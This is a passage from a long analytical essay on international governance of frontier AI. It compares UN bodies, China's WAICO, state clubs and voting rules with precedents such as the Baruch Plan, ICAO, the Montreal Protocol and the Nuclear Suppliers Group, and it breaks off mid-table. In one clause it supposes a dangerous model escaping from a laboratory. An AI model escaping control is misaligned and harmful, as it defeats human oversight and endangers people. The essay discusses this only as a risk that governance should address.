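The UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to own or manage all atomic activities that might endanger world security, and to license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the control system worked, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

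The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months, and it insisted on keeping the veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. It also expected to be outvoted, because most UN members usually sided with Washington. The American government would not give up its bombs before it could check that nobody else was making them.

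On December 30, 1946, the commission approved a report based on the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing its work. The General Assembly then endorsed the main findings by a large majority. The endorsement had no practical effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

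The dispute over the veto was only one cause of the American plan's failure. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme, and neither government trusted the other enough to go first. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought the veto clause did more harm than good. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to confront it, whatever the voting rule. The clause gave Moscow another reason to refuse and would have added little to enforcement.

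Removing a veto also requires the consent of the states that hold it. An AI authority could punish the United States or China over either state's objection only if both had agreed in advance to give it that power. In 1946 the United States led in nuclear technology and proposed international control of it, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States leads in AI in 2026 and rejects international control, while China says it supports stronger cooperation through the UN.

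### The September 2026 call and the Security Council debate

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on September 21, 2026. Hindustan Times lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the 22 who endorsed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The call asks developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

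Their most ambitious proposal is the possible UN institution for standards and verification, which Guterres welcomed. Governments would have to negotiate its powers and voting rule. If the General Assembly created it by resolution, no state could veto its creation, but it would have no legal authority over developers. A treaty could give it that authority, but only in the states that ratified it.

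At least four of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain and France) had not signed the call when it launched. India did not sign either, according to The Indian Express. A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition to international standards, since Britain and France both argued for them in the Security Council two days after the launch.

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on September 23. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, citing the research group Security Council Report. The Council had held broader debates on AI in 2023 and 2024. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda, so those that oppose a global standard cannot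 use the veto to block discussion of it.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify their capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. According to Stanciuc, he added that these standards should not entrench the leading companies.

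The American position was much less favourable. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, quote the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice at international meetings (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). This position leaves room for voluntary cooperation on testing but almost rules out a binding Security Council standard, at least under the current administration.

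China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also attacked efforts to keep a technological edge through monopoly and urged support for open-source AI. The speech gives little sign of whether China would accept outside testing of its companies' models. China favours a larger role for the UN, but it did not endorse the September call for mandatory tests either. China, rather than the United States, might veto a restriction on open-weight models.

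Among the other members' representatives, British foreign secretary Ed Miliband promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared AI with the early days of atomic energy. The Financial Express article *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'* also quotes Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, as warning that hesitation now could lead to catastrophe later. Liberia could speak and vote as an elected member of the Council, but any of the five permanent members could have vetoed a proposal it supported.

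### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has built an open body of its own. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO is outside the UN system, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A Chinese official had earlier said that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

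The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, together with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Nicaragua is the remaining founder. Neither the United States nor any European Union member signed. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa as founders, and the leaders of all three also endorsed the September call, so WAICO and the call are not strictly rival camps.

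WAICO gained eight more signatories at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed. 第一财经's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify, on November 6, and that its foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries.

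RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, alongside making AI systems work together and supporting open-source AI. However, a standard that lets two products exchange data is very different from a safety standard that can stop a release. China's accompanying promises, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), include 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are good reasons to join, but they have little to do with testing frontier models.

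Official announcements describe WAICO's aims and functions but not its voting rule. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published the founding agreement, but its account of the text does not cover voting either. If members decide by consensus, any of the 38 could block a safety standard. If adoption requires two thirds of all members, a standard would need 26 votes, and any 13 members could block it.

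The voting rule matters less than usual in WAICO because China is the only member with frontier developers. If the other 37 members outvoted China and adopted a strict test, China could decline to apply it to Moonshot or DeepSeek, and the test would then cover no frontier developer. China therefore has a de facto veto over any WAICO testing standard. If China supported a strict test, WAICO could help spread it among countries that use Chinese models, but the test would still not cover American companies.

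### How large bodies get past a single objector

Several older organisations with nearly universal membership have made technical rules for decades without giving each member a veto. They do this partly by letting a majority decide and partly by making a state's objection less damaging or harder to raise.

| Field | Votes needed to adopt | What stops the rule for everyone afterwards | What one objecting state can do |
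|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation standards | Two thirds of a 36-member council | Disapproval by a majority of all member states | Declare that its own rules differ |
| Ship safety amendments | Two thirds of the parties voting | Objections from more than a third of parties, or from parties with at least half of world tonnage | Object in time and stay exempt |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Two thirds of the parties voting, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Nothing | Comply or withdraw |

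The International Civil Aviation Organization has 193 member states, but a council of 36 adopts its standards. Adoption takes 24 votes, so 13 council members can block a standard. The member states elect the council every three years and reserve seats for the states most important to air transport, so the major aviation powers are nearly always on the council, but none has a veto. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, a state that finds a standard impracticable can keep its own rules if it notifies the organisation of the difference.

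In aviation, states have a reason to avoid using an opt-out like this, which could otherwise make a standard meaningless. Members are obliged to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews only if these meet the international minimum. A state can therefore depart from a standard at home, but other members may refuse to let in aircraft that fall short, and its airlines may lose routes.

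If a similar council adopted a test for dangerous biological capabilities in frontier models and the United States declared a difference, American developers would have no duty to run the test. Other states could still refuse to admit untested models, which would put commercial pressure on companies that sell subscriptions abroad. The pressure would be much weaker on a developer that releases open weights for free, and it would not address a model that causes harm inside the laboratory or escapes from it. Unlike an aircraft, which has to land in another country to do business there, a dangerous model may do damage abroad without any state's permission.

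**Shipping.** Safety rules for ships show how much difference it can make whether a government's silence counts as consent. Under a 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments were slow to do so, and the amendments they negotiated between 1966 and 1973 never took effect. The 1974 convention that replaced it uses a procedure called tacit acceptance for most technical rules. Once parties adopt an amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object.

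Tacit acceptance is very effective against delay. In a body of 193 states, a testing standard would no longer have to wait for more than a hundred parliaments to approve it, and blocking it under the one-third rule would take 65 objections. Tacit acceptance is much less effective against determined opposition. The American government would object within the deadline, and the standard would then take effect everywhere except in the country with the leading developers.

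In shipping, such objections have less effect partly because officials in foreign ports can inspect visiting ships and detain unsafe ones. An AI agreement has no obvious equivalent of a port. Control over access to data centres and cloud services comes closest, but most of the largest data centres are in the United States, so if the United States objected to a standard, it would also be the state best placed to enforce it.

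The tonnage test lets states with at least half of the world's merchant fleet block an amendment, and usually several states must act together to reach that share. If an AI body measured computing power instead, the United States could probably reach half alone, which would give it a formal veto.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has the strongest of these procedures. If its parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits, called adjustments, take effect six months after formal notice and bind every party, including those that voted against them. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but objectors know that the others could call a vote.

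The Montreal Protocol's voting rule prevents one satisfied member from keeping a modest first standard in place. The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. New evidence of damage to the ozone layer and better substitutes also contributed, by making tighter limits easier to accept.

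Adding new chemicals requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed on an amendment to control hydrofluorocarbons, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

An AI treaty could likewise separate changes that members can make by vote from those that need ratification. It might list the required tests and let members vote to raise a pass mark or lower the size at which a model needs testing. These changes would bind the United States even if it opposed them, provided it had ratified the treaty and stayed in. But adding a test for a danger that nobody foresaw when the treaty was written would need a new ratification, and those tests may matter most because the technology changes so quickly.

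The protocol requires majorities among both developed and developing countries. Both groups are large, so no single state can block its group's approval. If an AI treaty put states with frontier developers in a group of their own, that group would currently contain only the United States and China. A majority would require both states, so each would have a veto.

### Rules adopted without the states that have to follow them

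Critics object that in an open body, a majority of states without developers can adopt rules that no developer will follow. This happened with nuclear weapons in 2017, when 122 states voted for a treaty banning them and one voted against. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined. The treaty has been in force since 2021 but has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable, which is difficult to measure.

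The UN's work on cyber operations is a closer comparison, since it also concerns digital technology and a few states with far greater capabilities than the rest. It began in 2004 with a small group of government experts that worked by consensus and included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. According to The Indian Express, the experts took about a decade to establish that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 they agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed them.

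The experts deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. The next year the Assembly set up two parallel groups, a new expert group backed by the United States and a group open to all states, sponsored by Russia. The Russian proposal passed by 119 votes to 46, with the United States voting against it. The open group worked by consensus, and in 2021 both groups reaffirmed the same 11 norms. A permanent UN forum has since replaced the open group, and the forum's conclusions are still non-binding.

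This record supports only part of the objection. The majority did overrule the United States, but only on where states would hold talks. The rules themselves came from a process in which the major cyber powers had a veto. Russia's AI resolution, voted on in November, similarly supports existing forums without requiring anything of developers. This history gives little reason to fear that small states will use the General Assembly to impose strict rules on frontier laboratories.

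But the consent of powerful states did not ensure compliance. Russia had helped write the norm against attacks on critical infrastructure. In December 2015, the same month that the Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, though Russia denies responsibility. For AI, this suggests that a testing standard without inspections might fail even if the United States and China both accepted it.

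A testing standard might be easier to check than a cyber norm. States conduct cyber operations secretly and can deny them, whereas companies usually announce their models and sell them openly, so outsiders would notice a missing test report. This advantage would disappear for models that a company keeps for internal use or develops for its government.

The Indian Express column concludes from the cyber talks that governments can agree on norms only when the main adversaries take part, and that a consensus process that takes ten years is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. It argues that norms without enforcement have some value because they create habits of consultation and a common vocabulary. For AI, it recommends broad agreement on capability thresholds and incident reports, with international inspections reserved for the most capable systems. It proposes that middle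 powers design this arrangement now, in a form that the United States and China could join later.

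## Standards set by small clubs of states

A club of states can leave out governments that want no safety standard, and the benefits it reserves for members give outsiders a reason to join. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both proposed such clubs in mid-2026.

### The case for a club

Small groups reach agreement more easily. If each member is 95% likely to accept a standard, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, would reach consensus 70% of the time, while the whole UN almost never would.

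A standard for frontier AI also depends on only a few states. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, American companies controlled nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, while China had 15% and Europe 5%. American companies also design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. An agreement among half a dozen governments could therefore cover almost all frontier training.

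Members can also withhold access to chips or models from a country that refuses an AI standard. With pollution, by contrast, a country that refuses to make cuts still breathes the cleaner air that its neighbours' cuts produce.

However, a small club can still set lax standards. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) describes a split between the G7's European members, which have strict rules for the riskiest AI systems, and the Trump administration, which has been removing rules. Under consensus, a G7 standard could be no stricter than the United States would accept. A club can exclude lax states only if it doesn't need them, and a frontier AI club needs the United States more than any other member.

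### Who may join

Different admission tests produce very different clubs.

| Admission test | States likely to pass | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | The G7, Australia, South Korea | Leaves out China's developers |
| Capability (hosting a frontier developer) | The United States and China | Leaves out nearly everyone exposed to the risks |
| Place in the chip supply chain | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Many governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state |
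| Acceptance of the rules | Any state that signs | Signing is cheap for states with nothing to test |

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the alliance test. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the proposal as a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Altman's forum would admit countries mostly on whether they accept the rules. That seems fairer, but a state with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by accepting a rule on testing frontier models. If the forum decided by consensus, it could fill with members that add little to safety and can each block the next standard.

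### India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets common rules for exporting nuclear materials and equipment. Seven supplier states began meeting in 1975 in response to India's nuclear test the year before. Members change the guidelines by consensus and then write the changes into national law, as VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains. They also admit new members by consensus. An applicant doesn't have to meet formal criteria, according to Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

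India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016. The group's 48 member governments met in Seoul the following month but reached no decision (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). China, a member only since 2004, led the campaign against India (Strategic Study India, 2016). Its stated objection was that India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Arms Control Association) quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that the door was open, but that members should first discuss whether to change the criteria.

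China may not have been the only obstacle. South Asian Voices reports that Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Brazil, Switzerland and Turkey also raised concerns, and Williams (2016) argues that several members had serious doubts about India's non-proliferation policies. But most members supported India, so it would probably have got in under majority rule. Consensus also makes it hard to tell how strong the other objections were, because a government with mild doubts doesn't have to defend them while China is blocking India.

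Pakistan applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) a few days after India. The Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG* describes this as part of a strategy coordinated with China to keep India out. India said that, once a member, it would not block Pakistan, but no rule could have held it to that promise. The positions of India and China were reversed in the Missile Technology Control Regime, which India had just joined and which had turned China down over its record on proliferation. Kumar (2016) points out that India could now veto a Chinese application there.

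In a club that decides by consensus, the first of two rivals to join can keep the other out. One solution is to admit both together. The World Trade Organization approved China's membership on November 10, 2001 and Taiwan's the next day, after Taiwan had waited for years with its terms largely settled. An AI club that wanted to include both China's developers and Taiwan's chip factories would probably need a similar arrangement. It would also need a name for Taiwan that Beijing could accept.

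Each admission also makes the next one harder. If every member is 99% likely to accept an applicant, a group of seven admits it 93% of the time, but a group of 48 does so only 62% of the time. The European Leadership Network (2023) describes this problem in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where many states outside the group can export sensitive nuclear technology, which is a reason to admit them, but each new member makes consensus harder. The group's web page still lists 48 participating governments.

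India had already obtained much of what it wanted without becoming a member. In 2008 the group exempted it from the rule that importing countries must open all their nuclear activities to international inspection. The exemption gave India access to nuclear trade but no veto over the group's decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, the United States pressed for the exemption, which some other members were reluctant to grant.

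An AI club could do the same on purpose, by offering models and chips to any country that follows its rules while keeping votes for a smaller group. The countries without votes would probably resent this. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

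A veto over the rules does not make members follow them. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India, although 32 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 34 members had said that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. The group's guidelines are voluntary, and it had no means of stopping the shipment.

### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

A club assesses a state when it applies to join, but the state then keeps its veto for as long as it is a member. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on civilian goods with military uses, including advanced chips and the machines that make them. It has 42 members and decides by consensus. Its predecessor, CoCom, was meant to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. When Wassenaar replaced it in 1996, Russia joined as a founding member because Western governments hoped to include it in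 a common system.

After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia became the main target of export controls by its fellow members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. American and European officials say that Russia has since blocked most of the important additions to the arrangement's lists, though members have still agreed on some smaller changes. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's consent.

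The other members have worked around the veto on changes to Wassenaar's common list by passing matching controls as national laws, which the veto can't block. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others wrote similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology into their own laws. The United States then let companies export many of these items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave more governments a reason to adopt such controls. The European Union added similar items to its own list in 2025.

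This worked because Russia makes few advanced chips, so the other members didn't need its cooperation. If the United States blocked a testing standard in an AI club, the remaining members could adopt the same standard nationally, but it would not govern how American companies train their models.

Informal clubs can exclude a member more easily than formal organizations can. The G8 had no charter and no formal votes, so after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the other seven members met without it as the G7. Because the G7 is also informal, it cannot bind its members to anything.

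### Making it costly to stay out

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way for a club to attract reluctant members. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A country would then join if the tariff cost it more than complying.

He tested this in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with tariffs from zero to 10%. He looked for stable coalitions, in which no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving.

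| Carbon price per ton of CO₂ | Participation in the model |
|---|---|
| Any price, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Low tariffs bring in all or nearly all regions |
| $50 | A tariff of about 5% brings in most regions |
| $100 | Many regions stay out even with a tariff of 10% |

Participation drops at high carbon prices because the cost of complying grows faster than the price. If each additional ton costs more to cut than the last, doubling the price can make a country cut twice as much at twice the average cost. Its total cost then quadruples, while the tariff it avoids by joining stays the same. A club with a strict standard and a mild penalty will therefore struggle to attract members.

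The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, but they might. China answered American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Governments have not tried Nordhaus's design. The G7 launched the Climate Club in 2022, and more than 40 countries have joined, but it has neither a common carbon price nor a tariff.

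Altman's proposal offers a reward instead of a penalty. In the Financial Times on July 1, 2026, he called for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and act as a check on the developers. The forum would make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", he wrote in a passage quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries would first adopt the standards and in return receive stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”*.

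A general tariff hurts any country that trades with the club. Losing American models would hurt Kenya or Brazil much more than China, which has its own. Altman's reward of access to American models is therefore most attractive to countries with no frontier developers, whose compliance matters least for a testing standard. These countries could still help by refusing to host untested models or by sharing reports of incidents.

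Open-weight models further reduce the reward for joining. Suppose access to the best closed model is worth 100 to a country and the best free alternative, a few months behind, is worth 85. A country that stays out then loses only 15, and it will refuse any rules that would burden it more than that. These numbers are invented, but the relation holds generally. The forum could demand more if closed models pulled further ahead, and less each time someone released a strong open-weight model. American companies can also weaken the forum this way, as Amazon did by releasing Ergo.

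The reward also depends on one government's promise. Every member of Nordhaus's club would charge the tariff, whereas the US government alone decides whether American companies may serve foreigners, and it had cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models weeks before Altman's article. Other governments can easily believe that they would be excluded for breaking the rules, but they have less reason to believe that compliance would guarantee access during, say, a trade dispute.

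### The US-led forum

Altman had raised the idea on June 17, at a G7 summit lunch in France where heads of government met AI executives. According to Semafor, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said afterwards that the governments and companies were uniting around a forum where "the different democratic countries" would develop standards and might also secure continued access to frontier models.

An OpenAI official said Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate rules for banks and markets. The board decides by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations, so each government puts the agreed standards into its own law. Members review one another's progress, and a country with weak bank rules may have to pay more to borrow.

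The comparison only partly fits the G7 proposal. China and Russia both belong to the Financial Stability Board, so an AI body modelled on it would have a broader membership than a forum of democracies. It might also be less effective, since lenders don't charge a country more for failing to test AI models. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wanted the G7 to accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

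In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* described a softer arrangement. It asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, with special attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists the subjects as how much research AI systems do inside a company, which automated research needs immediate human review, and how to classify incidents. The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, and would build on AI institutes in ten countries, including Japan, Kenya, India and Britain but not China.

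OpenAI specified that the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to adopt them. No government would therefore need a veto, because it could let a strict text pass and then leave it out of national law. Members may agree on strict texts quickly, but none would have to follow them. It is also unclear how this fits with Altman's July proposal, since the forum would have to decide whether a country that declines a standard still qualifies for access.

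Without binding votes, whoever writes the draft would hold much of the power. If an American agency ran the process, the United States would set the agenda. OpenAI presents this as an advantage for Washington, arguing in a passage quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* that leading now will determine whether the United States "shapes the global AI framework". OpenAI also says that the standards should not favour particular countries or companies, but other governments may find this hard to reconcile with its case for American leadership.

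### The US-China dialogue

A club of only the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers, but each member would have a veto even under majority rule. There would be no third member to break a tie or propose a compromise that isolates the objector.

In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Afterwards, Trump ruled out slowing down, CBS News reports. He also said he would "rather not integrate" with China because the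 United States was so far ahead.

Sharing news of incidents is about the least two rivals can agree to do, but even this takes several steps. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Either government could insist on a high threshold, and neither could easily find out what the other had withheld. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

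The talks moved slightly further in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also relays the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

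Competition between the two countries continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So far the two governments have agreed on things that require neither to give up much. They haven't announced a shared test that could delay a release, which would require both to give something up.

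### Partnerships of mid-sized economies

Other states could form a club without either power. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that "bridge powers" could pool computing capacity and researchers to build competitive frontier models within a few years, though they would probably need much more investment to keep up afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, by contrast, has proposed an American-led project to build artificial general intelligence.

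*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* makes the same case. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. That number includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work for American companies, so it may overstate how many a new project could hire. The computing figures are less encouraging, since countries other than the United States and China have little more than a tenth of the world's capacity. In response, the post argues that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral built models close to the leading ones while spending less.

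Such a club might find it easy to agree on strict rules, because at first none of its members would have a leading developer to protect. For the same reason, the rules would not apply to the companies that matter most. If the club built a frontier model, its members would no longer depend on Washington for access and could more easily refuse a weak American standard. But they would also have a developer of their own to protect, and one more competitor at the frontier could make everyone less willing to slow down.

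The 20 countries and the European Union behind the September call to control frontier AI are one possible starting group. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes that the Netherlands, home of ASML, is among them. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not join, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, though the call remains open to more countries.

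President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer an agency inside the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Enikos' *AI*, he told Politico that he had left the agency's form open so that nobody would reject it just for being part of the UN. Norway's prime minister hoped that the G7 or the G20 would take up the idea.

GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* explains that coalitions of such countries often struggle because they can't coerce the United States or China and their members want different things. France, for example, pressed the European Union to lift sanctions on a Russian oligarch, and Luxembourg then demanded the same for another. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says in the article that these coalitions do best when they work on narrow issues and don't confront the great powers directly. A shared system for reporting AI incidents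 would meet both conditions, while a licensing rule for American models would meet neither.

### Whether a club can start small and widen

Jordan Ryan objects to a coalition of democracies mainly because the dangers would cross its borders. A Chinese model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten members and non-members alike. He argues that a closed group would lack two things any control system needs, because it couldn't inspect developers outside it and the states it expected to comply would have had no part in writing the rules. He points to the NPT and its inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

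Ryan admits that negotiators have failed to agree on an inspection system before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of talks. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early, through the UN General Assembly. A supporter of clubs could draw the opposite lesson, since one powerful state's objection ended an open negotiation.

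Supporters can also reply that a club may begin with a few states and admit others once its rules work. Amodei's essay treats universal participation as a long-term aim. Many international bodies have grown this way. Founders would be more willing to admit rivals if they could keep some control afterwards, but they have had mixed success in keeping it.

| Club | Growth | What founders kept |
|---|---|---|
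| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 members to 48 | The same veto as every other member |
| Financial Stability Board | From a forum founded by the G7 to the G20 and other financial centres | No formal privilege |
| European Union | 6 members to 27 | No special vote, but newcomers accept existing rules |
| Antarctic Treaty | 12 voting members to 29 | A permanent vote, which later members must earn |

When the Financial Stability Board replaced the Financial Stability Forum in 2009, it gave Brazil, Russia, India and China as many seats as the G7 countries. The forum's founders gave up formal control but kept a good deal of influence. The board's chairs have come from Italy, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, all of which belonged to the forum.

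The founders of the European Community, which became the European Union, kept an advantage through the rules they wrote before others joined. In 1970, as entry talks began with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, the six existing members agreed on a common fisheries policy that opened members' waters to one another's boats. The applicants had much richer fishing grounds but had to negotiate from a policy they hadn't helped to write. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing. Once a country joins, it can also block later applicants. Bulgaria, a member since 2007, blocked the start of entry talks with North Macedonia in 2020.

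The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 protects its founders most clearly. The 12 original parties keep their votes permanently, but a state that joins later can vote only while it carries out substantial research there. The voting members make decisions by consensus, including whether to give another state a vote. In 2024 they failed to agree on applications from Canada and Belarus.

An AI club could copy the Antarctic rule and give newcomers a vote only while they submit their frontier models for testing. A newcomer that refused testing would lose its power to block new standards, but one that followed the existing rules could still veto stricter ones. If the United States kept its vote whether or not it complied, China would have an obvious reason to stay out.

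Admitting China on equal terms would remove that complaint, but if the club decided by consensus, China could veto any later standard. The founders could prevent this by adopting majority voting before China joined. The United States would then have to accept that the other members could outvote it too.

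## Votes weighted by money, and approvals counted twice

The United States may not want to join a body where its vote counts no more than New Zealand's. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to the money they put in. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank work this way. In January 2026, William MacAskill proposed an American-led project, also with weighted voting, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

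### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose four members hold 52, 20, 15 and 13 votes. If decisions need a simple majority, the member with 52 votes decides everything, however the other three vote.

If a decision needs 67 votes, the member with 52 cannot pass it alone. Adding the member with 20 makes 72, and adding the member with 15 makes exactly 67. Adding the member with 13 makes only 65, and those 13 votes don't change the result in any other combination either.

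The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures this. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls a member "critical" if it can turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving. To calculate the index, one lists every possible coalition, counts how often each member is critical, and divides each member's count by the sum of all the counts.

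| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
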